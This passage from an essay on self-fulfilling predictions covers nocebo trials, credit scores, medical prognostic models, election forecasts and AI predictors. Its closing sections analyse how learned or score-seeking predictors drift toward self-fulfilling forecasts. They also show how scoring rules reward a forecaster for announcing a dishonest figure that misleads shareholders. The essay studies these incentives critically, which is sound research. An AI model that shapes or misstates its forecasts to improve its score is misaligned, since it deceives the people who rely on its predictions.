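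The post's author has since withdrawn its main argument, about how a predictor would choose between the two forecasts, but the example doesn't depend on that argument.

Bob's reaction to the hostile forecast can be sensible. Suppose he thinks Alice is either hostile and will denounce him whatever he does, or wary and will treat him as he treats her. If she denounces him, having spread rumours first reduces the harm to him. The numbers are the values of each result to Bob.

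| What Bob does | If Alice is hostile | If Alice is wary |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads rumours | She denounces him: 3 | She denounces him: 3 |
| Tries to make peace | She denounces him: 0 | She supports him: 10 |

If the chance that Alice is hostile is *h*, making peace is worth 10(1 − *h*) on average, so Bob should spread rumours only if *h* is above 70%. Suppose he starts with *h* at 50%. If he treats the forecast of a denunciation as evidence of Alice's intentions, he raises *h* to nearly 100% and spreads the rumours. But if Alice is wary, she had no plan to denounce him, and the forecast comes true only because he spreads the rumours after hearing it.

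Premise 3 fails again because Bob mistakes a prediction about how Alice will respond to him for a prediction about what she already intends. In Biggs's example, the police who attack a crowd because they believe it is violent make the same mistake.

Bob is also less likely than the company owner to discover his error. The owner may later check the old accounts and see that the business was healthy. But Bob sees Alice denounce him publicly, as he would have if she had been plotting all along, and Alice can point to the rumours as proof that she was right about him.

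It would help to give Bob two conditional predictions, that Alice would denounce him if he spread rumours and that she would support him if he made peace. He would make peace if he believed both, but the second is hard to believe for someone who is already sure that she is plotting.

### Side effects that nobody chooses

A patient who reads that a tablet may cause muscle pain can feel muscle pain because she expects it. Doctors call this a nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of a placebo effect. This effect violates premise 1, because the warning does not act through her choices.

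The avoidance argument therefore doesn't apply to nocebo effects, because it requires that recipients can choose against outcomes they dislike, and this patient never chose the pain. Her dislike of it doesn't protect her, and may make things worse if it leads her to watch for every twinge. Disbelieving the leaflet may also spare a patient the symptom, whereas the woman who thought her forecaster was a fraud lost the benefit of a warning.

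The British SAMSON trial measured how much of this happens with statins, which lower cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin, Placebo, and No Treatment* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Each received twelve bottles, one for each month of a year, in random order. Four contained a statin, four identical placebo tablets, and four were empty. The patients rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone app every day, and 49 of them completed the year.

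The average symptom score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in placebo months and 16.3 in statin months. The placebo therefore raised the score by 7.4 points and the statin by 8.3, so about 90% of the increase on statins also appeared on placebo. Expectation would explain a smaller share of everything patients felt in statin months, because about half of the statin-month score was present without any tablets.

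Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate the percentage separately for each patient and then average the results. That produced a meaningless figure, because some patients had no more symptoms on statins than without tablets, and dividing by a number close to zero gives enormous ratios. An independent statistician advised them to pool the patients first. The change matters little for the main finding, which is clear from the three averages alone. A more important limitation is that all the patients had already had bad experiences with statins, so the 90% doesn't apply to everyone who takes the drug.

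Patients with symptoms can harm themselves by choosing to stop treatment. In SAMSON, patients could stop taking a month's tablets if the symptoms became intolerable. They did so in 22% of statin months and 17% of placebo months, and their symptoms eased equally quickly after stopping either. A patient at home who stops her statin and feels better within days will naturally blame the drug, and she loses its protection against heart attacks.

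NEJM Journal Watch describes a larger trial, StatinWISE, that gave 200 patients with muscle symptoms three two-month periods on a statin and three on placebo. According to *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, it also found no significant difference between the two. But it had no periods without tablets, so it can't separate nocebo effects from aches that patients would have had anyway.

Neither trial tested what happens when nobody mentions side effects. *Finasteride 5 mg and sexual side effects* (2007) describes a trial that did. Its researchers gave 120 men with enlarged prostates the drug finasteride for a year without naming it. They told half of the men that it might cause erectile and other sexual problems, "but these are uncommon". Among the 107 men who finished, 43.6% of the warned men reported at least one such problem, compared with 15.3% of the others. The men reported their own symptoms,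 so some of the difference may be because the warned men noticed or mentioned problems that the others ignored. Giving the warning also seems to have made it less accurate, since it described as uncommon the problems that more than four in ten of the warned men went on to report.

More recent research suggests that patients hear many unnecessary warnings. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 blinded trials with 123,940 participants. Of 66 side effects listed on statin labels, 62 were not significantly more common on statins than on placebo. These included memory problems, depression and disturbed sleep. The 66 did not include muscle symptoms or diabetes, which earlier analyses had covered. Statins do cause a small excess of muscle symptoms, in about 1% of patients. The comparison doesn't show that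 the warnings caused the other complaints, since many people sleep badly for other reasons.

Nocebo effects are also harder to produce on demand than the finasteride result suggests. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (Kube, Kelley and colleagues, 2026), researchers put an inert cream on healthy volunteers and warned them that it might make them itch. In one experiment, 11% reported itching. In another, with a higher stated likelihood, 17% did, no more than in a group told nothing about itching. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* (Church, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 experiments with mixed results. In one of them, psychiatric patients given no information about side effects reported more of them than patients who were informed.

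Young volunteers who wait a few minutes for an itch may have less to notice than older men who spend a year on a drug. Warnings can produce symptoms, or at least reports of them, but nobody can yet reliably predict which ones will.

### Would better information help?

A defender of the avoidance argument could reply that the company owner, Oedipus and Bob would have escaped the harm if they had been better informed. This is largely right. The owner needed to know what his profit would be if he stayed open, Oedipus needed to know who his father was, and Bob needed to know how Alice would respond to an offer of peace. With that information, each could have avoided the harm by doing what was best for himself.

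But the information has to be specific. An owner who has only read about self-fulfilling predictions knows that a forecast of zero might be one, but not whether his company is sound. If he ignores all gloomy forecasts, he will keep his company open even if it is doomed. The conditional prediction he needs may also be hard to make. If owners who hear a forecast of zero nearly always close, a predictor that learns from past cases has little evidence about what happens when they stay open.

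Information also helps less once other people hear the forecast. If the owner's bank and best employees hear a forecast of zero profit, they may leave, and he may then be right to close a company that he knows was sound. Similarly, if Alice reads a forecast that Bob will spread rumours, Bob has to understand the situation and also convince Alice that he does.

Even accurate information about nocebo effects has uncertain benefits. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* summarises a 2025 review by Spotts and Geers of 21 controlled studies in which researchers taught people about the nocebo effect. The results varied widely. In a headache experiment, the explanation had reduced, at two minutes but not at four days, the symptoms that people blamed on an inert tablet.

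The SAMSON patients each received a year of their own symptom scores and discussed them with a doctor and a nurse. Six months after the trial, half of the 60 were taking statins again, including ten who had stopped tablets early during the trial because they couldn't bear the symptoms. There was no comparison group, so some of them might have gone back to statins anyway, although none of the 60 intended to when they joined the trial.

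## When the people who act are not the people affected

A company owner who misreads a forecast bears the cost himself, so he has good reason to look for his mistake, but a lender who misjudges a borrower may lose nothing. Suppose a woman wants to borrow $1,000 for a year. The lender uses her credit score to estimate her chance of default and sets the interest so that loans like hers break even. (To keep the sums simple, the lender has no other costs, and anyone who defaults repays nothing.) The more she owes, the harder it is for her to repay.

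| Forecast chance of default | Interest rate | Amount she owes | Actual chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | $1,053 | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | $1,250 | 20% |

Both forecasts are fixed points, and the lender breaks even on both, but the more pessimistic one adds almost $200 to the borrower's debt and makes her four times as likely to default. The avoidance argument doesn't apply to her, because the recipient of the forecast is the lender, which has already charged for the risk, and she may never see her score.

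In 2014 the law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale complained that credit scores can create the financial distress they are supposed only to indicate. Competition limits the problem if the forecast fulfils itself only in part. If the woman's chance of default at 25% interest were 8%, the lender would earn 15% on average, and a rival could win her over by charging less. But when the forecast fulfils itself completely, loans at 25% make no profit to attract a rival. A lender might profit by offering her a loan at 8% interest, if she would then default only about 6% of the time. But it would have to know that, and it can't learn it from her record as a 25% borrower.

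### Mistakes that look like success

King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions are troubling even apart from the harm they do, because the outcomes don't reveal the error. People usually find out that a forecast was bad when something else happens. But if a lender wrongly scores a hundred borrowers at a 20% default risk and the prediction fulfills itself, about twenty of them default, and auditors who check the scores find nothing wrong.

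The main example is about three police captains who use software to predict where crime will be high. A bug has made the predictions random, and nobody knows. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime, so the software seems to work. Another only changes which officers patrol those places. Her crime figures don't match the predictions, so she starts looking for the fault. The third keeps her officers away to spare them stress, and her figures don't match either. Only the captain who sent extra officers sees no sign of the fault, and she will probably trust the software more next month. If the programmers then add her crime figures to their data, the error spreads to later predictions.

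It is also hard to hold anyone responsible. The company that produced the credit score can say it only made a prediction, and the lender can say it only relied on one. King and Mertens think both mistakenly treat the borrower's risk as a fact about her that their own actions don't affect.

They are right that accuracy is a poor test of such predictions, but other tests exist. The lender could randomly pick a few of the borrowers with 20% scores, charge them 5.3%, and see how many default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes similar hold-out groups in medicine, in which patients don't get the treatment a model recommends. King and Mertens accept that a control group would expose the problem, but point out that people often need to act on a prediction before anyone can run a proper study. A lender at least has an incentive to run the test, since it might find customers it could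 profitably charge less, but the police captain has no such incentive.

### Doctors who expect a patient to die

Unlike lenders, doctors usually care a great deal about the people whose outcomes they predict. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) describes an unconscious patient, Chris, whose brain tests predict a "poor outcome", meaning death or a lasting disorder of consciousness. The doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and Chris dies.

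The prediction came true, but the death doesn't show whether Chris could have recovered. Mertens calls the prediction "transformative" if Chris would have recovered with more treatment, and "operative" if the outcome would have been poor anyway and the prediction changed only how it came about. Nobody can tell afterwards which kind it was, so a doctor who was wrong about the patient's chances can't learn from the mistake.

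The doctors mean well and would keep treating Chris if they knew he could recover, but they have taken "the outcome will be poor" to mean "the outcome will be poor even with treatment". The owner who closed a sound company made the same mistake, so premise 3 fails here too. A family may still reasonably decide to withdraw treatment because a small chance of waking up isn't worth what the patient would have to go through, and then the forecast has helped them make a decision they would stand by.

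### A model that gets better as patients do worse

Hospitals increasingly use statistical models to decide who gets treatment, and they usually judge a model by how well it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) showed that using a model can harm patients even if it predicts well.

In one example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to give it only to the patients a model predicts will live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

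An invented example shows how this affects the model's record. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months whether or not they get radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive for six months if they get it and 20 if they don't.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
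|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The AUC is a common measure of discrimination, or how well a model separates patients who survive from those who don't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here the new policy causes twenty more deaths, and the AUC rises because the patients with the worse forecasts now survive even less often.

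Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting. Before the model arrives, either everyone gets the treatment or nobody does. Afterwards, the hospital treats only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, the forecast depends on one yes-or-no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall once the hospital uses it, which is a looser standard than a fixed point. For a treatment that helps both groups, or at least harms neither, their results come to this:

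| Who got the treatment before | Who gets it now | AUC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Those with the better outlook | Rises | Harm |
| Nobody | Those with the better outlook | Rises | Benefit |
| Everyone | Those at higher risk | Falls | Harm |
| Nobody | Those at higher risk | Falls | Benefit |

The table leaves out cases where the change in treatment affects no one. The AUC depends on which patients the hospital favours, while the harm depends on whether the hospital has withdrawn or introduced a useful treatment. So a change in the AUC alone doesn't show whether patients are better off. A hospital that starts giving a useful drug to high-risk patients may drop the model because its predictions have got worse. The intensive care unit with the 70% threshold also gave its extra care to the patients at higher risk.

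Calibration is more informative. The model forecast 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive, a gap that anyone who checks will notice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay well calibrated after its introduction only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. They also note that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination. If the hospital responds by retraining the model on its new records, the model will correctly forecast 20%, and a calibration check will no longer reveal a problem even though the patients still go without the treatment.

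Their setting is deliberately simple, and hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one. But the worrying case in the first row of the table is plausible, because doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some doctors access to a model and then compare how the patients fare, because comparing accuracy can't show whether the model helps patients.

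### What studies of cardiac arrest can show

Doctors have worried most about self-fulfilling forecasts in patients who remain in a coma after cardiac arrest. Many of these patients die after doctors withdraw treatment, so researchers rarely see what would have happened if treatment had continued.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre. Of these, 1,431 had died after withdrawal of treatment, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more.

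This figure is high partly because it counts every case in which at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. All the experts did so in just 16% of cases. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in 14% of cases, and all of them did in only 18 cases, or about 1%. However, the experts may have been too pessimistic. They knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where nobody finds out whether such patients could have recovered. When the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcomes, the experts did recognise their good prospects. This shows that the experts can spot clear cases, but not that they can tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance.

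Without such estimates, the data show only that between 26% and 86% of the whole group could have done well. The lower figure assumes that every patient with an uncertain outcome would have died anyway, and the higher figure assumes that all of them would have recovered. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that an earlier decision influenced. This would stop a model from treating those deaths as proof that the patients could not have recovered, but it leaves a sample of patients whom doctors considered worth treating, and they are unlikely to resemble the rest. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, found that models about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes could give quite different forecasts for the others. Tests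 on the known cases therefore can't show which model to trust when a patient's treatment is in question.

Another approach is to study patients whose doctors kept treating them. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose after three days and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A third of them were doing well a year later. Sixteen patients had two or more bad signs on tests within two weeks, such as absent reflexes or a severely abnormal brain recording, and none of them did well.

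This is good evidence that some grim forecasts are right without anyone making them come true, and studies in South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal was rare or did not happen, found the same. But with only sixteen patients, all of them would do badly about one time in twenty even if each had a 17% chance of doing well. Doctors and families also knew the test results, which could have influenced later care. Timing matters a great deal too. One patient who had two bad signs in the first week had none by the second, and did well. Doctors often withdraw treatment between the third and tenth day, when such a patient could still look hopeless. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* mentions patients with brain injuries who survived and recovered well after doctors had delayed withdrawal only to arrange organ donation.

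### What teachers expect of pupils

In Rosenthal and Jacobson's school experiment, the children named as "bloomers" gained about 12 IQ points on average over the year, and the others gained about 8. The named children gained about 15 points more than their classmates in first grade and about 10 more in second, but there was little or no difference in the higher grades.

The researchers only raised teachers' expectations, to avoid harming pupils, so the experiment doesn't show what a pessimistic forecast would have done. A teacher who expects a pupil to fail may set easier work out of kindness, and the pupil then learns less. Like the doctors who withdraw treatment, such a teacher would mean well but misjudge what the pupil could do.

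King and Mertens add that a forecast of success can come true without any extra learning if the teacher marks the pupil's essays more generously. Teachers have much less discretion when marking a multiple-choice test.

Later research suggests that the effect is smaller than it first appeared. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of studies in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* and concluded that teachers' expectations do fulfil themselves, but usually only a little. Typical correlations were 0.1 to 0.2, and even at 0.2, expectations account for 4% of the variation in pupils' results. The effects seemed more likely to fade over the years than to build up. Teachers' expectations mostly matched later results because the teachers had judged their pupils correctly. Jussim and Harber did find signs of stronger effects among pupils from stigmatised groups. They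 thought it unclear whether expectations change intelligence at all.

In 1984, Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 experiments of this kind and found a likely reason for the modest effects. Telling teachers that certain pupils were promising made a difference mainly when the teachers had known the pupils for two weeks or less. A teacher who has watched a child work for months has better evidence than a psychologist's list. A lender who knows a borrower only through a credit score has no such evidence, so the classroom results are probably a poor guide to how self-fulfilling credit scores are.

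### Election forecasts

An election forecast can't please all its recipients, because they want opposite things. If a forecaster announces that a candidate has a 90% chance of winning, her supporters are delighted and her opponent's are dismayed. Either group can make the forecast more or less likely to come true, though one might expect her supporters to help it and her opponent's to resist it.

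| Reaction | Do these people like the forecast? | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's supporters take heart and vote | Yes | Helps it come true |
| The leader's supporters feel safe and stay at home | Yes | Works against it |
| The other side's supporters rally and vote | No | Works against it |
| The other side's supporters give up and stay at home | No | Helps it come true |

Bandwagon effects can also come from undecided voters who want to be on the winning side or who take a candidate's lead as a sign of quality, and underdog effects can come from sympathy.

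People on either side may stay at home because voting takes time and one vote almost never decides an election. Premise 5 therefore fails, as it did for the neighbours who needed two people to build a flood barrier. A small drop in turnout on one side can change the result. If 52% of voters prefer the leader and turnout is 70% on both sides, she wins, but she narrowly loses if turnout among her supporters alone falls to 64%.

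In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested how people react to election forecasts. Forecasters used to report mainly expected vote shares, but many now report each candidate's chance of winning, which makes the same race sound far more one-sided. A candidate expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, has about an 84% chance of winning. In one experiment, Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Those who saw the chance of winning were more certain of the result than those who saw vote shares, and some people confused the two figures. In another experiment, participants played a game in which voting cost money and their side earned money if it won. They voted less when the announced chances were more lopsided, but lopsided vote shares had no similarly clear effect.

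Westwood and colleagues suggested that forecasts might have lost Hillary Clinton votes in 2016, when many sites gave her a high chance of winning. There are good reasons to doubt that anyone can show this. Their game, which charged a fee for voting, leaves out habit and civic duty, which bring many people to the polls even when the result is obvious. In the survey data they cite, people who expected a clear winner were less likely to report voting, but people with little interest in politics might both expect a clear winner and stay at home. Without the forecasts, voters would still have had polls and pundits, most of which also favoured Clinton. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave her about a 71% chance on the eve of the election, which might have made readers who had thought her victory certain more likely to vote.

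Evidence from real elections is stronger on turnout. Until a reform in 2005, some French overseas territories voted after the mainland's exit polls had revealed who would be president. Rebecca Morton and colleagues (2015) estimated that knowing the result lowered turnout there by about 11 percentage points and made those who voted more likely to choose the winner. An ordinary forecast should have a smaller effect, because exit polls are nearly conclusive. *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* cites a 1994 study by Stephen Ansolabehere and Shanto Iyengar, which also found that television reports of polls moved voters towards the leader.

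A result that looks settled probably keeps some people at home, but which side loses more votes probably varies from one election to the next. A forecaster who accounts for this may still find a correct figure, as Simon showed, but announcing it could change who wins.

### Prediction as power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in her 2026 book *Prophecy* that predictions about people are often a way of exercising power over them. She explains the argument in *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026). Predictions sound like descriptions, but she compares them to what the philosopher J. L. Austin called speech acts, because there are no facts about the future yet to describe. Speech acts, such as marrying a couple or giving an order, do something instead of describing something. When a technology executive announces that everyone will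 soon use AI for everything, she thinks the executive is really telling people to buy it.

Her example of a job applicant in *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026) is closer to the credit score. An algorithm rates the applicant as unemployable. Other companies use similar software trained on similar data, so they all turn him down, and the vendor can then cite his unemployment as proof that the algorithm was accurate. Véliz concludes that nobody should make predictions about individuals to decide who gets a job, a grant or bail. She accepts forecasts about whole populations, for example in public health, and forecasts about things, because a forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains.

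The executive's customers hear the prediction and can refuse to buy, so Véliz's advice to treat predictions as "invitations for defiance" could work for them. In effect, she is urging people to do what the avoidance argument assumes they already do. But the applicant can't defy the algorithm, because it is the employers who act on it. He needs some power over them, such as a right to see the prediction and challenge it.

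Véliz doubts that the applicant could challenge it even then, because a prediction, unlike evidence about what he has done, can't be shown to be false. This goes too far, since employers could hire some of the people the algorithm rejects and see how they perform, and the applicant could point out errors in the data about him. But he can't show that he himself would have done well, and a rule based on his qualifications would be easier to challenge. Véliz also stretches the idea of a command when she applies it to weather forecasts, since someone who takes an umbrella after hearing that it will rain isn't obeying anybody.

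The main objection to her rule is that institutions have to allocate scarce help somehow. The University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI* lists organ transplants, loans, jobs and apartments among the things now allocated by prediction. There aren't enough organs for everyone, and a surgeon who refuses to predict who will benefit still has to choose a patient.

The radiotherapy example suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose the hospital can treat only 100 of its 200 patients. Six months later, 80 of the 200 are alive if it treats those with the best outlook, about 90 if it holds a lottery, and 100 if it treats those whom radiotherapy would help most. Using a forecast of how patients will fare is therefore worse than using none, which supports Véliz. But using a conditional prediction of how each patient would fare with and without treatment saves more lives than the lottery,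 and her rule would forbid it because it is a prediction about individuals.

But a hospital can make such conditional predictions only with recent evidence about the patients it would otherwise turn away. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. People who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below that threshold, so they no longer get ECMO and more of them die. If the technology later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital won't find out unless it sometimes makes an exception and treats one.

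## Which self-fulfilling prediction gets made

The woman who borrowed $1,000 had a 5% chance of default if her credit score implied 5%, and a 20% chance if it implied 20%. Either forecast would have been correct, so the lender's wish for accuracy doesn't explain why she got one score rather than the other. The explanation must lie in the forecasting method, and most methods don't take into account what anyone wants.

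### A donor who gives one pound less

In an extreme example from Stuart Armstrong, a donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict how much he will give, and then replaces the cheque with one for a pound less than the prediction. If the charity predicts £1,000,000, it gets £999,999. The only accurate prediction is £0, because he can't give less than nothing. If he adds a pound instead, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

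A charity that wanted money would predict £2,000,000 either way and accept being a pound out. But a forecaster who has to be exactly right can only announce £0 to the donor who subtracts. The baseline, which is the £1,000,000 on the original cheque, doesn't affect this, and neither does the size of the deduction, since a penny would have the same effect. Suppose the charity meets one such donor after another and always predicts what the last one gave. Its prediction falls by a pound each time, from £1,000,000 to £0 over a million donors. Because each prediction along the way is only a pound out, anyone who checked its record would think it an excellent forecaster.

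Armstrong concedes that this donor is implausible. Real donors usually have reasons for the amount they give, and he thinks self-confirming predictions in politics mostly give a small nudge to a situation that could have gone either way. So in practice the prediction and the baseline tend to be fairly close.

A small change to the example supports him. Suppose the donor gives his original figure a weight of *w* and the charity's prediction *P* a weight of 1 − *w*, and then takes off his pound. He gives

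*w* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *w*) × *P* − 1

and the accurate prediction is 1,000,000 − 1/*w*. With equal weights, that is £999,998. Even if his own figure counts for only one part in a thousand, it is £999,000. The accurate prediction drops to £0 only when his own figure counts for one part in a million. So the baseline keeps its hold unless people take almost everything from the forecast. They come closest to doing so when they mainly want to know what everybody else will do, as in a bank run, or when the forecast gives them an idea they would never have had otherwise.

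### Retraining on data the predictor has influenced

Many companies do with software what the charity did by hand. They train a predictive model on recent data, use it, and then train it again on data that its predictions have influenced. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that this process can keep hold of the underlying facts even when the predictions have a strong influence. The main example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. In a simple version,

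watch time = *q* + *βp*

where *q* is the watch time a video would get from its quality alone, *p* is the prediction, and *β* is the strength of the prediction's influence. If *β* is 0.5, retraining settles on predictions of 2*q*, so better videos still get higher predictions. If *β* is above 1, the predictions grow without limit. But Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on high predictions makes them settle in proportion to quality again, however strong their influence is.

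The penalty makes the predictions inaccurate. Suppose *β* is 2 and the developers set the penalty so that each new prediction is a fifth of the last observed watch time. The predictions settle at a third of *q*, and the watch times at five-thirds of *q*. The platform still ranks the videos correctly, but each prediction is only a fifth of the actual watch time, so none is self-fulfilling. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that extra penalties of this kind may eliminate the equilibria that mattered.

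Viewers benefit from Hardt's result only if *q* measures something they value. The mathematics would be the same if *q* measured how angry a video makes people. The ranking can also reverse if some videos respond more to promotion than others, which Hardt's analysis allows by letting *β* vary between videos. A video with a *q* of 3 and a *β* of 0.2 settles at 3.75 minutes, and one with a *q* of 2 and a *β* of 0.6 settles at 5 minutes. Both predictions are right, but people spend more time on the worse video because it gains more from promotion.

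In Armstrong's donor example, *β* is exactly 1. The part of the donor's behaviour that doesn't depend on the prediction is the missing pound, not the million, so the pound determines where retraining leads.

### A learner that ignores its own influence

In a comment on Maxwell's first post about the Predict-O-Matic, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes a predictor that drifts towards one self-fulfilling prediction without anyone choosing it. Each round has two possible outcomes, A and B. If the predictor announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1%. If it announces B, B always happens. The predictor doesn't account for the effect of its announcements. It treats A as having the same unknown probability in every round, estimates that probability from past rounds, and announces A with that probability and B otherwise.

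Let *f* be the share of announcements that are B. All of them come true, and so does B after one in a hundred announcements of A, so the share of outcomes that are B is

*f*′ = *f* + 0.01(1 − *f*)

This is larger than *f* unless *f* is already 1. If the predictor announced B half the time, B would occur in 50.5% of rounds, and the predictor would have to raise its estimate. The same happens at any other share below 100%, so the predictor can only settle on always announcing B.

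The formula doesn't include how much B is worth to anyone. The predictor ends up announcing B whether A means that Alice and Bob make peace and B that they fall out, or the reverse.

How long this takes depends on the predictor's memory. Suppose its developers retrain it each time on only the latest large batch of rounds, and it starts by announcing B 10% of the time. It announces B half the time after 59 retrainings and 90% of the time after 219. But Kosoy's predictor gives all past rounds equal weight, so each new round counts for less than the one before. On average, its history must become about 10³⁰ times as long before its share of A halves. Kosoy's result is still correct in the limit, but luck in the first few rounds would matter far more to anyone who used such a predictor.

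The drift also depends on announcing outcomes at random. Kosoy has a good reason for this, since the predictor might have to produce something long, such as a future president's inauguration speech. The single most likely speech would be very atypical, and nobody could list the probabilities of all possible speeches. But for a simple choice between A and B, a predictor could announce whichever it gives the higher probability. If it initially gave A the higher probability, it would announce A, A would happen 99% of the time, and it would never get evidence about what happens when it announces B.

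The avoidance argument affects this model through the assumption that B always comes true. If people dislike B and can prevent it, a prediction of B should sometimes fail. Let *a* be the share of predictions of A that come true, and *b* the share of predictions of B that do. The predictor then settles where B's share of the announcements is

(1 − *a*) / [(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)]

With *a* still at 99%, the results are:

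| Predictions of B that come true | Share of announcements that are B in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 80% | 5% |

Even occasional resistance can make a predictor much less likely to announce a bad outcome. If people prevent B just one time in twenty, the predictor goes from always announcing it to announcing it about one time in six. But this works only if the bad prediction is less reliable than the good one. In a bank, a stray rumour may cause an announcement of calm to fail, while an announcement that everybody will withdraw gives each depositor a reason to do so. A predictor of this kind would drift towards announcing runs.

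### Why training doesn't look for the easiest prediction

The post *Predictors as Agents*, which introduced Alice and Bob, originally argued that a predictor would choose more purposefully. If it could make either the feud or the peace come true, it would announce whichever was easier to predict, because that would earn it a better score. A very capable predictor might even find a speech that makes listeners repeat it and then behave extremely predictably.

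In a retraction, the author explains why this is wrong. Suppose the predictor gives prediction A a probability of 70% and prediction B 30%, and people fulfil whichever one they hear. The data it learns from will contain 70% A and 30% B. Training makes the predictor's output more like its data, so the proportions stay roughly the same, even if B is much easier to predict. The predictor gets better at predicting the details of A, but training never compares this world with one that contains more B.

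Kosoy's formula gives the same answer. If every prediction of either kind comes true, *f*′ equals *f* and the predictor doesn't drift toward either kind. It drifts only if people fulfil one prediction more reliably than the other, which is different from one being easier for the predictor to work out. The retraction still allows a milder bias. Learning methods tend to favour simple patterns, so simpler self-fulfilling predictions should get more weight.

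However, the retraction depends on the training method. In the comments on Maxwell's post, Lukas Finnveden considers a predictor that makes forecasts about the real world, waits for the results, and changes at random in proportion to its error. Versions that happen to make accurate self-fulfilling predictions would survive, while others would keep changing. Maxwell replies that this is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for what its actions bring about. The two largely agree once they clarify which kind of training each means, but Finnveden adds that developers might train a predictor this way while believing they were only teaching it to predict.

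### A forecaster who wants the best score

Some forecasters do choose their predictions for the score. A scoring rule gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a chance of *q* but announces *p*, and let *S*(*p*, *q*) be the score she expects, where higher is better. The rule is proper if

*S*(*q*, *q*) ≥ *S*(*p*, *q*) for every *p*

so she can never do better than by announcing what she believes. It is strictly proper if every other announcement does worse. Squared error, counted as a penalty, is strictly proper.

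This definition treats *q* as fixed. If the announcement changes the chance of the event, *q* becomes *R*(*p*), and the definition no longer guarantees honesty. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point unless it is completely certain. This can be true even if there is only one fixed point and people react only weakly.

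Squared error shows why. If the actual chance is *r*, the expected penalty can be split into two parts:

(*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

The first part measures how far the forecast misses. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and it is largest when *r* is one-half. Suppose a forecaster starts from a fixed point, where the first part is zero, and exaggerates slightly. The miss costs her almost nothing, because the square of a small number is tiny, but if people react in the direction of the forecast, the event becomes noticeably more certain. So she exaggerates until the two effects balance, which happens when

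*p* − *R*(*p*) = *R*′(*p*) × (*p* − ½)

where *R*′(*p*) is the slope of the response function. If the balance lies beyond 0 or 1, she announces 0% or 100%.

In the market whose chance of crashing is 0.1 + 0.3*p* after a forecast of *p*, the honest forecast is about 14%, with an expected penalty of 0.122. But a forecaster does best by announcing 0%, which lowers the chance of a crash to 10% and her expected penalty to 0.10. Her forecast misleads the shareholders, but it also makes a crash less likely than an honest forecast would.

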